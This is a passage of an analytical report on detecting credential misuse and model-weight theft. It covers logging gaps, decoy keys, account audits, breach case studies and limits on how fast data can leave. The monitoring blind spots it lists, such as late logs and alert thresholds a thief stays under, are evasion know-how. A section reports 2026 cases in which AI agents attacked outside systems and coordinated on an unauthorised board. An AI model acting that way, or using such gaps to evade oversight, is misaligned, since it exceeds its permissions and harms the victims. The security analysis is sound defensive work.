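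File logs can be switched on without anyone examining them. Expel, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, says it offers no detection on Google's Data Access logs and uses them only to assess and investigate alerts. A customer who relied on Expel alone could therefore have a complete record of a theft but receive no alert. AWS notes that file-level events are often high in volume, which may be why a monitoring company would choose not to run detection rules on them. Volume is a weaker reason for a store of model weights, because few people and programs should ever read it.

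Google also removes the most useful facts, the user's email address and network address, from the Data Access log when a logged-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's console. The audit logs don't cover public files, so a change that makes a file public should trigger its own alert.

Google lets customers add information to each request, such as the name of the job or the reason for access. A developer could require this for every read of the weights and raise an alert when the job name is missing or unknown. An intruder who has studied earlier requests could copy a valid name, so the developer should also check that the job was running at the time.

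Detection rules may never check log records that arrive late. If a customer misconfigures the storage for its logs, AWS keeps trying to deliver them for 30 days. But Google Cloud's *Understand rule replays and MTTD* explains that some types of rule ignore any event that arrives seven or more days late. If a company fixed its log storage after two weeks, the oldest recovered records would reach Google's system too late for those rules.

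A missing time zone can cause a milder version of the same problem. Google treats a log without one as Coordinated Universal Time, so an entry from New York at 10 a.m. can look five hours old when it arrives. The system may then leave the entry for a later run, and an alert that should take 20 minutes could take most of a working day.

An analyst checking an alert may also have to wait for records of what else the intruder has done. Microsoft says that entries in its audit log become searchable between 30 minutes and 24 hours after the event. michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data* quotes a Microsoft statement that the usual time for core services such as email is 60 to 90 minutes, and adds that Microsoft guarantees no particular time.

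### Intruders who outlast the logs

The longest intrusions avoid logging almost entirely. BRICKSTORM, the hidden-access program in Mandiant's cases, runs on network-edge devices that can't run endpoint detection software, which watches ordinary computers for suspicious activity. Many of these devices send no standard logs to the company's monitoring system, so better detection rules would not have helped.

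Mandiant describes a related gap in hypervisors, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's disk without logging in to that virtual machine. Mandiant has seen attackers use this technique to extract databases of accounts and passwords. It would presumably also work on a disk that holds model weights, and the virtual machine's own access log would have no record of the copying.

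By the time somebody finds such an intrusion, the earliest logs are usually gone. The average BRICKSTORM intrusion went undetected for 393 days. A company that keeps logs for 90 days would have no record of the first 303 days, and one that keeps them for 180 days, Microsoft's standard, would have none of the first 213. Without those logs, the company can't tell which credential the intruder first used or which files they copied, and may have to assume they copied every file they could reach.

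Keeping logs for longer lets investigators search old records once they learn what to look for, such as a network address that another victim has reported, though it doesn't make live rules any faster. Google's system offers these searches as "retro hunts". They are audits of the logs, and they can find misuse that no rule caught at the time, if the logs still exist.

Mandiant also recommends sending logs to a central store immediately, so that an intruder who wipes a machine can't erase its history. If a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs, that should raise an alert. Mandiant also advises companies to test regularly whether their critical systems are producing the records they should. This test is a periodic audit of the monitoring system, and it is the obvious way to find a device that has sent no logs for a year.

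### Keys planted as bait

A honeytoken is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any use is suspicious, so a detection rule doesn't have to separate odd behaviour from normal behaviour, which avoids many false alarms.

Security researchers have planted many live-looking AWS keys in public places to see how quickly someone would try them. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test by the company Cybenari. prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, which appears to be a translated account of the same test, describes how the researcher put one key in each location and received an email whenever anyone used it. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports an earlier test in which attackers took a minute to find and abuse a key on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

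Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a larger experiment. The company put a live key in each of 75 private code repositories. It then made the repositories public, 15 for each of five periods ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours. The repositories stayed undiscovered for about six minutes.

| Where the key was | Test | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Cybenari | Under 60 seconds |
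| GitHub | Comparitech | 1 minute |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Cybenari | 119 seconds |
| GitHub | Cybenari | 127 seconds |
| Private repository made public | Codatus | About 6 minutes |
| Pastebin (shared text) | Cybenari | 50 minutes |
| The researcher's web server | Cybenari | 47 hours |
| Docker Hub (packaged software) | Cybenari | 6.9 days |

Cybenari's figure of 6.9 days for Docker Hub is doubtful. In a similar test by Clutch Security, attackers tended to exploit keys on both GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). Cybenari's result may be due to chance, since it had only one key on Docker Hub, or attackers may have started scanning the site more closely between the two tests.

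Periodic checks will almost never find a publicly leaked key before a thief does. If a company scans GitHub for its own keys once a day and a thief needs 127 seconds to find one, the scan would come first in about one case in 700. Log monitoring detects the thief only after they have used the key, but it can end the misuse after minutes instead of hours.

These times run from the leak to the first use, and the alert comes later. A decoy that relies on CloudTrail can't raise an alert until AWS delivers the log, which by Cox's figures nearly always takes about five minutes or less. One author at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes reports on network threats, posted AWS keys to GitHub and was receiving email alerts within minutes. He soon got so many that he turned them off, and almost all of them came from one company. Even a detector with no false alarms in the strict sense can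 therefore send its owner too many alerts, at least if the decoy is somewhere public.

### Would a careful intruder take the bait?

RAND noted that many experts are skeptical of honeypots, the broader family of decoy systems that includes these tokens. The planted-key tests are only weak evidence against that view. They show that strangers, many of them running automatic scanners, will try a key they find in public. An intruder working for a government inside a developer's network has more reason to be careful and more time to look around.

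According to *PHANTOM* (2026), such an intruder might recognise a decoy by its generic name and default region, which are typical of keys made from a template. Real keys have account names that match the organisation's services. A skilled attacker can see the difference, and so can a scanning program tuned to the patterns of real credentials. *PHANTOM* therefore proposes decoys that copy the organisation's names and habits.

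Even a perfect decoy works only if the intruder tries it. Suppose an intruder finds 20 keys on a research cluster, two of them decoys, and tries five at random. The chance that at least one of the five is a decoy is

1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16) = 45 percent

With ten tries the chance rises to 76 percent. But an intruder who already knows which key opens the weight store will use only that key, and an engineer who steals through their own account will use only that account. So the decoys would mostly catch people who search for the right key, and nobody seems to have measured how many weight thieves would need to.

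Unlike ordinary logs, decoys still work after someone has copied them off the company's systems. If a thief copies a folder containing a decoy key and tries the key a month later from another country, the alert reveals a theft that the company's monitoring missed. The alert comes too late to stop the copying, but it may be the only sign that the copying happened.

A decoy can also help to date the theft. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers left a password in decoy storage areas and changed it every hour. When someone used a password, the researchers could tell in which hour that person or an accomplice had obtained it, even if the two connected from different addresses. A developer could do the same with decoys on each of its servers and learn from one alert both where the leak was and roughly when it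 occurred. The experiment also suggests that developers can expect little help from outside, since after nine days Amazon had warned the researchers about two of their 120 storage areas.

Password databases can contain decoys as well. A system stores several false passwords, called honeywords, beside each user's real one, and raises an alarm if anyone logs in with a false one. A thief who steals and cracks the database shouldn't be able to tell which is real. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) examines attackers who also know the same users' passwords at other sites. This assumption is realistic, since a 2020 count cited in the paper found more than 15 billion stolen credentials on criminal markets. If an employee has reused a password, the thief can pick the one that matches.

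### Spotting misuse from behaviour

An intruder who avoids the decoys may still behave differently from the credential's owner. Microsoft checks sign-ins for properties that are unfamiliar for that user and rates each case as low, medium or high risk. If Microsoft has found the password in a leak, it always rates the risk as high. It is also testing separate detections for AI agents.

Sign-in checks are much better at detecting stolen passwords than at detecting insiders. An engineer who steals weights signs in from the usual laptop at the usual hour, so any unusual activity will appear only after sign-in, in what they read or copy.

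Researchers often test detectors of credential misuse on two public datasets, but neither closely resembles weight theft. One is Carnegie Mellon University's CERT insider threat dataset, in which a program generated the working days of invented employees, a few of whom steal data or commit sabotage. A detector can do well on this dataset by learning how the program generates an ordinary day, but that helps little with real engineers, whose habits change with each project.

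Los Alamos National Laboratory released real login records from its own network, with a red team's activity labeled. Because the ordinary users are real, false alarm rates measured on this dataset are more informative than rates measured on simulated users. But the red team imitated outsiders who move from computer to computer with stolen credentials, so the results don't reliably show how well a detector would catch an engineer who uses only their own account.

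A high score on either dataset also doesn't show that detection is quick. Many of these detectors score a whole day of each employee's activity at once, so they can't raise an alert before the day ends. Because misuse is so rare, even a very low published false alarm rate could produce enough false alerts to hide the genuine ones.

For AI systems, the argument for logging is stronger than the evidence that it works. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list insider access to model files as one way someone could steal a deployed model. They call for audit logs that match each kind of threat to the records that would expose it. This is a sensible way to find missing logs, but the work is a position paper, and its proposals still need testing with staged thefts.

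### What a review of accounts and permissions finds

Logs cover only credentials that somebody has used, so a badge log probably would not have shown the unneeded permissions at Livermore. A review starts from the list of existing accounts and permissions, so it can find unused ones before anyone misuses them.

Finding dormant accounts requires both the logs and the account list. Suppose a company has 2,000 accounts and 1,850 of them appear in the last 90 days of logs. The reviewer can identify the other 150 only by checking the account list. These are candidates for removal, but the reviewer still has to work out which belong to people on leave and which are emergency accounts that are supposed to be unused.

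Microsoft keeps a "last sign-in" date for each user, which makes dormant accounts easier to find. According to Microsoft, the date can take up to 24 hours to update, so an account that an intruder started using within the past day may still look dormant. The date also reflects attempted sign-ins, so a stranger guessing passwords could make an abandoned account look active. The sign-in log is a better source when the date matters.

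Excess rights are easier to check automatically. AWS's Access Analyzer reads the policies attached to encryption keys and other resources and reports any that give access to someone outside the organisation. It uses logical analysis of the policies, so it can report a mistake that nobody has exploited. But it treats everyone within the customer's chosen "zone of trust" as trusted. If that zone is the whole company, the tool won't report that a marketing employee can decrypt the weights.

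Reviews can also find what an intruder has left behind. Mandiant has seen attackers issue themselves certificates and create administrator accounts that bypass multi-factor authentication and keep working after passwords are changed. A reviewer could find these on the lists of certificates and administrators.

Old keys need checking for a similar reason. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker could use a key that the organisation should have revoked. This risk comes partly from how organisations replace keys. They usually add the new key while the old one still works, so that services have time to switch, and then remove the old one. If nobody removes it, a thief who holds the old key can still use it, and the log will show only that a valid key was used.

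The agency adds that replacing keys more often doesn't automatically improve security, because each change has its own risks. It asks key owners to audit access regularly and confirm that people with special privileges still need those privileges, but doesn't specify how often.

A leaked key with no expiry date works until somebody revokes it, so someone has to notice the leak. Codatus warns that a company without enterprise tools would not reliably learn that a private repository had become public. A daily search for the company's own keys in public code would limit the exposure to about a day. Scanners would still find the key first, but a weight thief may not have found it by then, and revoking it takes little effort.

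A program can do much of this work without waiting for a quarterly review. It can compare the account list with the approved list every hour and report anything new, which makes the review nearly as fast as monitoring. Deciding whether an engineer still needs access to last year's weights is harder to automate, because somebody has to know what the engineer is working on.

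## What do investigated breaches show about how misuse was found?

In three well-documented breaches, alerts or unusual activity led to the discovery, but in two of them the misuse had gone on for months by then. The credentials were a signing key at Microsoft, an employee's login at the security company FireEye, and a Google engineer's own authorised access. At Microsoft, a simple check of the keys' age could have prevented the misuse. None of the perpetrators appears to have taken model weights.

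### An old signing key at Microsoft

When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft issues a digitally signed token, and its email service accepts the token because of that signature. Anyone with the signing key can therefore make working tokens for accounts they have never logged in to. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, describes how the group Storm-0558 did this with a key Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, the forged tokens also worked for business and government accounts. In May and June 2023 the group, which the panel links to the Chinese government, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals.

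The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, when its security staff saw anomalies in access to its email on 15 June. The next day, a rule the staff had written, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. They had worked out which applications normally open the department's mailboxes, and the rule searched a log of mailbox access for departures from that pattern. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal. Staff rated the alerts as moderate but contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June they had established that an intruder had accessed six accounts.

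Other victims took longer to find out, and so did Microsoft.

| Organisation | First known misuse | When it recognised the misuse | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 13 June | 16 to 19 June | 3 to 6 days |
| Commerce Department | 6 June | 23 June, when Microsoft told it | 17 days |
| Microsoft | 15 May | 26 June, when it realised that someone was using its key | 42 days |

Comparing the two departments is close to a natural experiment, because the same intruder used the same key against both. State had paid for a licence that included the mailbox log. Commerce hadn't, so it couldn't have run such a rule. Microsoft switched the log on for Commerce after the break-in, but it captured only new events, so Commerce had no record of its own of the earlier access. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later imitated the intrusion and concluded that the intruders couldn't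 have avoided leaving entries in that log where it was switched on.

Buying the log would not have been enough to detect the intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, and State's staff had spent three years learning what unusual mailbox access looks like. The intruder may also have behaved more conspicuously at State, which can't be ruled out with only two departments to compare.

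State's alert didn't end the misuse, because no one yet knew which credential to revoke. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruder had stolen an ordinary credential or taken over someone's device, and it took ten days to discover the forged tokens. During that time the intruder took data from Commerce, on 21 June, according to Microsoft's initial account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft's early advice had led it to suspect that the intruder was stealing tokens from those devices.

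The Board's dates for the end of the intrusion are not quite consistent, because it says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before Microsoft realised what the intruder was doing with it. Microsoft's own system no longer signed anything with the key, so any new token bearing its signature had to be a forgery. Storm-0558 kept trying to use the key after it was invalidated, and those attempts helped Microsoft work out how far the intrusion had spread.

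### When did the theft of the key happen?

The 42-day delay is a minimum. It runs from 15 May, a start date that Microsoft based on logs it normally kept for 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the misuse may have begun earlier. State noticed nothing until 31 days after 15 May, so traces of earlier misuse could have expired.

Nobody outside the group knows when it obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was created. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It found no crash dump containing the key, and corrected the announcement in March 2024.

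Microsoft still suspects that the theft of the signing key is linked to an earlier break-in, though it has no direct evidence. Between April and August 2021, Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network by using an authentication token captured from an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought. If the group also took the signing key then, the theft went undetected for about two years.

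The Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to such keys and analyse the logs continuously. It also recommends keeping the logs while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. For a key created in 2016, the logs would have covered more than seven years by 2023. They might have shown when the theft happened, even if no detection rule had flagged it at the time.

### What an audit of Microsoft's keys would have found

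Microsoft meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It was still replacing its consumer signing keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic warning when a key got too old. Anyone who compared the list of active keys with their retirement dates would have found this one, and an annual check would have taken place twice before the first known misuse in May 2023.

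The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key wouldn't have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept changing keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up alerts for ageing keys. This finding is the strongest evidence for auditing in any of the three breaches, but retiring the key because of its age would have prevented the misuse without revealing the theft.

An audit also helps only if somebody acts on its findings. Some of Microsoft's staff must have known that the company was no longer changing the keys, since it had decided to stop. The missing master keys at Livermore were also a known problem that went unaddressed for a long time.

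Microsoft could also have detected the forged tokens itself, on their first use, by checking them against a record of the tokens it had issued. Google can do this for many of its tokens, because it records them in a database when it issues them. A forged token would have no entry, even if its signature was valid. This combines auditing with monitoring, because the server checks an inventory each time someone uses a credential. The Board notes that the approach doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's login system. An AI developer that runs its own storage and login system wouldn't have that problem.

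### A second phone at FireEye

In late November 2020, FireEye, which then owned the investigation firm Mandiant, discovered that an intruder was logging in as one of its employees. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the discovery began with an alert that a second phone had been registered on the employee's account to receive login codes. FireEye could easily have dismissed the alert, because employees often register a new phone when a popular model comes out. But someone asked the employee, who hadn't registered one.

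The alert started out as "severity-zero", according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. That was evidently a low rating at FireEye, although Microsoft labels its most urgent incidents SEV-0. An analyst who handled alerts strictly in order of severity might have reached this one much later.

The intruders had been inside FireEye's network for "several months" when the company detected them, Mandia said in testimony reported in Dark Reading's *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye's network*. They might spend three hours on its systems one day, stay away for a week and come back for a couple of hours. He counted only several days of activity in that time, which left FireEye's rules with little to flag.

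The intruders got in through updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. They hid code in the updates from March 2020, according to the transcript of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2022). The code waited 11 days after installation before contacting its makers, so that nobody would link that contact to the update. It also shut down security products that might have noticed it. At FireEye the intruders immediately took keys and tokens, which let them log in the way employees did. Mandia told the senators that an attack is much harder to detect when the only sign is an employee's login, especially during a pandemic with everyone working from home.

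FireEye still had to find out how the intruders had got in. It put about 100 people on the investigation, most of them highly experienced, and they took the Orion software apart only after they had run out of other leads. The update contained 18,000 files, and the investigators had to deal with more than a million lines of low-level code. On 12 December, about nine months after the code first went out, FireEye told SolarWinds what it had found. The alert about the phone led to the discovery of one of the largest known espionage campaigns only because the investigators kept looking after they had dealt with the phone.

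A periodic review would also have found the phone, if the reviewer had asked employees to confirm which devices were theirs. The phone would have stayed on the account until someone removed it, so a monthly review would have found it after 15 days on average. An audit probably would have found nothing before the intruders registered the phone. They were using real employees' accounts, and the hidden code had arrived in an update from the real supplier, so a comparison with the list of approved software would have shown nothing unusual.

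Checking every new phone takes little staff time. FireEye had about 3,300 employees, according to Mandia's Senate testimony. If each of them changed phones every three years, the company would see about three registrations a day, and a staff member could confirm each one in a few minutes. An AI developer could do the same for everybody who has access to its weights. The staff member should contact the employee through a channel other than the account, because an intruder who controls the account could confirm the registration.

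FireEye's success, however, is a poor guide to how often monitoring works. More than 17,000 organisations installed the altered update, and the intruders went on to exploit about 100 organisations, by the US government's count. FireEye was the first to expose the campaign. According to Mandia, the companies that the intruders reached through SolarWinds did not know they had been breached until law enforcement or a business partner told them. Many presumably had logs and alerts too, but FireEye investigates break-ins professionally and already had the tools to investigate its own.

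### Copying by a Google engineer

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. His work on its supercomputing data centres gave him access to confidential information about its hardware, software and AI models, so he didn't need to steal a credential. According to the Justice Department's summary of the first indictment, he uploaded trade secrets to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

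The Justice Department alleged in its first indictment that he had taken more than 500 files, and raised this to more than 1,000 in a second indictment in 2025. It said the evidence at his trial showed that he had taken more than 2,000 pages. Prosecutors won convictions for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* reports that Google became alarmed in December 2023, after an engineer allegedly uploaded more files. Investigators then searched his past network activity records and found the earlier uploads, about 18 months after the first and seven months after the last. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024.

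Google had a serious monitoring programme when this happened. According to the indictment published by the Justice Department, automated tools and human analysts regularly examined a database of employee activity for signs of malicious behaviour. One check compared where an employee connected to the network with where their badge had opened a door. If the places differed, the system was supposed to notify a security team. Google also automatically restricted network access for staff travelling to certain countries, including China.

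According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Google engineer Ding's badge while Ding was in China. Comparing badge swipes with network logins could have exposed this, but only if Ding connected to Google's network while he was away and his real location was visible.

The badge had little bearing on detecting the copying, which went on for almost a year. An audit of his account would probably have found nothing wrong, since he had a legitimate reason for much of his access, and an inventory of files would have found nothing missing.

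A periodic review of the logs might have found the copying, since enough evidence existed for investigators to reconstruct the uploads afterwards. Monthly reviews of transfers to personal accounts would have happened about 11 times while the copying was under way, but it is uncertain whether the reviewer would have recognised it. More than 1,000 files over 346 days is about three a day, which an engineer could easily exceed in ordinary work. The destination would have been a better clue than the volume. If someone were stealing weights, the volume might reveal the theft, because weights are much larger than engineering documents.

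### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

AI developers have also been slow to notice what their own agents were doing. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. The finding came nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

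METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It also counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on a board they weren't supposed to have. A shortage of evidence therefore can't explain the nine days.

A second OpenAI case took longer to discover. Agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, six to eleven weeks later. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that dated back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. The disclosure date gives only an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to notice, because companies usually investigate before they publish.

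These dates are evidence of how long a developer can take to recognise the actions of programs that it runs itself, which often have valid access to its computers. They don't show that an agent used a stolen credential, but it would be optimistic to assume that the same developer would recognise misuse of an agent's credentials much sooner.

### The cases compared

| Case | Credential | First known misuse | What led to the discovery | Delay | What the other method might have found |
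|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Tokens forged with a stolen key | 13 June 2023 | Its own rule on a mailbox log | 3 to 6 days | Nothing in its own accounts, since the key was Microsoft's |
| Microsoft | The signing key itself | 15 May 2023 or earlier | A report from State | 42 days or more | A key two years past its retirement date |
| FireEye | Employees' logins | Some months before late November 2020 | An alert about a new phone | Several months | The phone, about two weeks after its registration |
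| Google | An engineer's own access | 21 May 2022 | New uploads in December 2023 | About 18 months | Nothing in an account audit, but perhaps the uploads in a monthly log review |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Not established | 11 July 2026 | An investigation after the victim's disclosure | 9 days | Not known |

Recorded activity or alerts gave the first sign in all three credential breaches, at State, FireEye and Google. This is only weak evidence for monitoring, because if audits and monitoring were equally likely to give the first sign, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of monitoring doing so in all three cases.

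The way cases become public also favours monitoring, because an alert becomes well known only if an intruder is already inside, while a successful audit often leaves nothing to investigate. If Microsoft had checked its keys in 2022 and retired the old one, Storm-0558 would have had a useless key, and there would have been no intrusion for a government panel to report on. Collecting more breach reports wouldn't correct this bias.

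Hindsight also makes it easy to say what an audit would have found. Everyone now knows to look for the second phone and the 2016 key, but an auditor in 2020 would have had hundreds of phones to ask about and no particular reason to suspect that one. Hindsight affects how we judge alerts too. State and FireEye both caught the intruder because somebody followed up an alert that seemed probably innocent, and nobody has published how many similar alerts other companies closed without investigating.

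These cases are well documented because they led to a government review, congressional hearings and a criminal trial. Smaller incidents rarely get such scrutiny. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Systems for sharing information about incidents ranked second in importance, after a national strategy for deterring AI theft or sabotage. Some of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies seem less likely to benefit from a sharing system than from many of the paper's other proposals.

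As of early October 2026, no AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that someone stole its model weights with a stolen or misused credential. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND counted show that weights do get out, but not when a credential was first misused or when someone noticed. The lack of a confirmed theft might mean that developers have protected their weights well, or that someone copied them without being noticed.

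## How fast must detection be to stop weights from leaving?

How fast detection must be depends mostly on how fast data can leave the developer's systems. Detecting misuse keeps model weights secret only if the developer shuts the thief out before the copying finishes. Copying a one-terabyte model over a fast connection takes about 13 minutes. If the developer limits how much data can leave, the same copying can take months or even decades, and a monthly audit may be early enough.

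### The race between detection and copying

Counting from the first misuse of the credential, the developer wins if

detection delay + response time < preparation time + transfer time

Response time ends when the developer cuts the thief off, and preparation time is the time the thief spends finding the weights before copying them. In the earlier example of the stolen access key, preparation and copying took 20 days and nine hours, but the company took 25 days to shut the thief out, more than four days too late. An engineer who already works with the weights needs no preparation, so the developer has only the transfer time to stop the theft.

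Transfer time is file size divided by connection speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which gives the following times.

| Connection speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |

These are minimum times, since the storage system or the thief's own connection may be slower, and larger models take proportionally longer.

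An alert about a single event takes about ten minutes to arrive on the big cloud services. At 10 gigabits per second, 750 gigabytes would have left by then, and an analyst would have three minutes to recognise the theft and stop it. Only an automatic block is likely to be fast enough. At 1 gigabit per second, a team could still stop the theft if it answered alerts around the clock, but not if it read them the next morning.

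Network speed doesn't limit a thief who uses a stolen badge to enter the server room with a portable drive. Copying a terabyte to a drive that writes 500 megabytes per second would take about 33 minutes. Stealing a drive that already contains the weights is faster, though the thief would also need the key if the drive is encrypted. An immediate alert from the badge reader would give guards time to act. Counting the drives, even every shift, would usually reveal the theft long after the thief had left.

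### How fast intruders and defenders move

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that the security company's response team investigated. In "the fastest cases", intruders took 72 minutes to get from first access to exfiltration. That figure describes the fastest quarter of intrusions, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*. A year earlier, it was 285 minutes. The company also mentions times of less than an hour in *The Briefing Behind the 2026 Global IR Report*. Some simulated attacks that used AI took less than 72 minutes, according to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*.

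The 72 minutes run from first access to the start of the exfiltration stage, so the developer also has the time the transfer takes. For a terabyte of weights, that would give the developer about 85 minutes in total at 10 gigabits per second, or nearly three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second.

A weight thief might be faster or slower than these intruders. The incidents come from many industries, where useful data may be easier to find than a few well-guarded files, so the thief might take longer. But the cases date from October 2024 to September 2025, and intruders may have become faster since. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, so it benefits if customers think they have little time.

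More logging alone may not speed up detection much. In many of the incidents, investigators later found the evidence in the victim's logs, but during the attack the security team had to piece it together from several unconnected sources. Palo Alto Networks says this slowed detection in the first minutes, when it mattered most.

Response can be much faster than detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. The access stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

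The contractors took no weights. But someone copying weights at 10 gigabits per second could have moved almost seven terabytes in those 90 minutes. Limiting output to a rate of one gigabyte a month would have reduced that to about two megabytes.

### How slow must the exit be?

A developer that knows how long it takes to detect and respond to a theft can work out how much data it can safely let out. If a thief needs 100 gigabytes for a useful copy of a one-terabyte model, the developer has to keep total unexplained output below 100 gigabytes during that time. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 108,000 gigabytes a day, far more than that limit.

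| Time for detection and response | Example | Highest safe output per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | A single-event alert with an automatic block | 14,400 GB |
| 100 minutes | The same alert, followed by a 90-minute response | 1,440 GB |
| 1 day | Staff read the alerts and act on them once a day | 100 GB |
| 14 days | Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 | 7 GB |
| 31 days | A monthly audit that never misses, plus a day to respond | 3.2 GB |
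| 122 days | Mandiant's median for espionage | 0.8 GB |

The two rows based on medians are optimistic, because half of the detected intruders stayed longer. The first three rows are also optimistic if the rule fails to flag the copying. A low output limit gives the developer more chances to detect a theft, but the developer still needs a way to detect it.

An alert can also limit how fast a thief who knows about it takes data. If a rule flags any account that sends out more than 10 gigabytes a day, a careful thief might send 9 and need about 11 days to take 100 gigabytes. The rule would never fire, but someone reviewing weekly totals could see that the account had sent out 63 gigabytes without an obvious reason.

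### RAND's output limits

RAND recommends output limits at the top three of its five security levels. At the third level, one option is to let researchers run any code on the machine that stores the weights, but allow only small results to leave. For example, each researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of about 50 accounts. At the fourth level, hardware such as low-bandwidth cables restricts total output across all network connections to around 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At the fifth level, no more than 50 gigabytes a month can leave the isolated network in any form, including drives and paper.

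The table gives the time a thief would need to use up the whole of each allowance and copy a one-terabyte model.

| Limit | Full terabyte | Useful copy of 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3: one account with 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8.3 years |
| Level 3: 50 such accounts together | 20 months | 2 months |
| Level 4: 5 percent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| Level 5: 50 GB a month in all | 20 months | 2 months |

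The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a useful copy of the weights is at most a tenth of the size of the original file. A copy that stores each number less precisely can take up a quarter of the space and still work well. In some model designs, a quarter of the weights might also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, those two reductions would make the copy 16 times smaller, so a factor of ten isn't especially cautious.

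Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) find in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression can shrink the volume further, so a developer should treat the two months as an upper estimate.

Level 5 includes all the measures from level 4, so the 5 percent limit on network connections still applies, even though the limits at level 5 look looser. The 50-gigabyte limit also covers data that people carry out by hand. Several people have to approve each such removal, and the storage device can hold at most a hundredth of the full weights.

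Some of RAND's examples for level 3 are inconsistent. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights a year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. But a single researcher who used the full monthly quota would take out 12 gigabytes a year, and 50 researchers would take out 600. A developer that wants to stay below 1 percent has to set the total first and then divide it among its researchers.

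RAND also gives 400 kilobytes an hour as a possible limit for a server and equates it with about 100 bits per second. The correct conversion is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND may have confused bits with bytes. The limit is still very strict, because copying a terabyte at that speed would take 285 years.

### When a monthly audit is early enough

A monthly audit has about a one in 3,200 chance of falling within a 13-minute transfer, so it would almost never stop one. If copying takes two months, at least two monthly audits will take place during it. The first might come on the second day, when there is little to detect, but the next would come when about half of a useful copy had left.

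The thief may be using approved accounts and staying within their quotas, so the auditor would need to compare the amount of data each account sent out with the work its owner was doing. For example, the auditor should investigate if 50 researchers who normally use a tenth of their quota all start using the whole of it.

A single intruder who controls all 50 researchers' accounts would have their combined allowance of 50 gigabytes a month, without any of the researchers conspiring. The list of accounts also matters, because an intruder who can create new accounts with their own quotas can exceed that total. With 500 accounts, a useful copy would take six days.

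A monthly audit is also no longer safe if the useful copy is smaller than 50 gigabytes (a twentieth of the full terabyte), because the 50 accounts could then transfer it out in less than a month, between two audits. Weekly reviews of outgoing data, or daily automated ones, would be safer.

Going by the delays in the breaches described earlier, the State Department would have detected a two-month theft before it finished, and Microsoft might have done so just in time. FireEye might have been too slow, and Google certainly would have been. If the thief had needed the full terabyte, the theft would have taken 20 months, and even Google, with its delay of about 18 months, would have detected it before it finished.

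### What Anthropic has published

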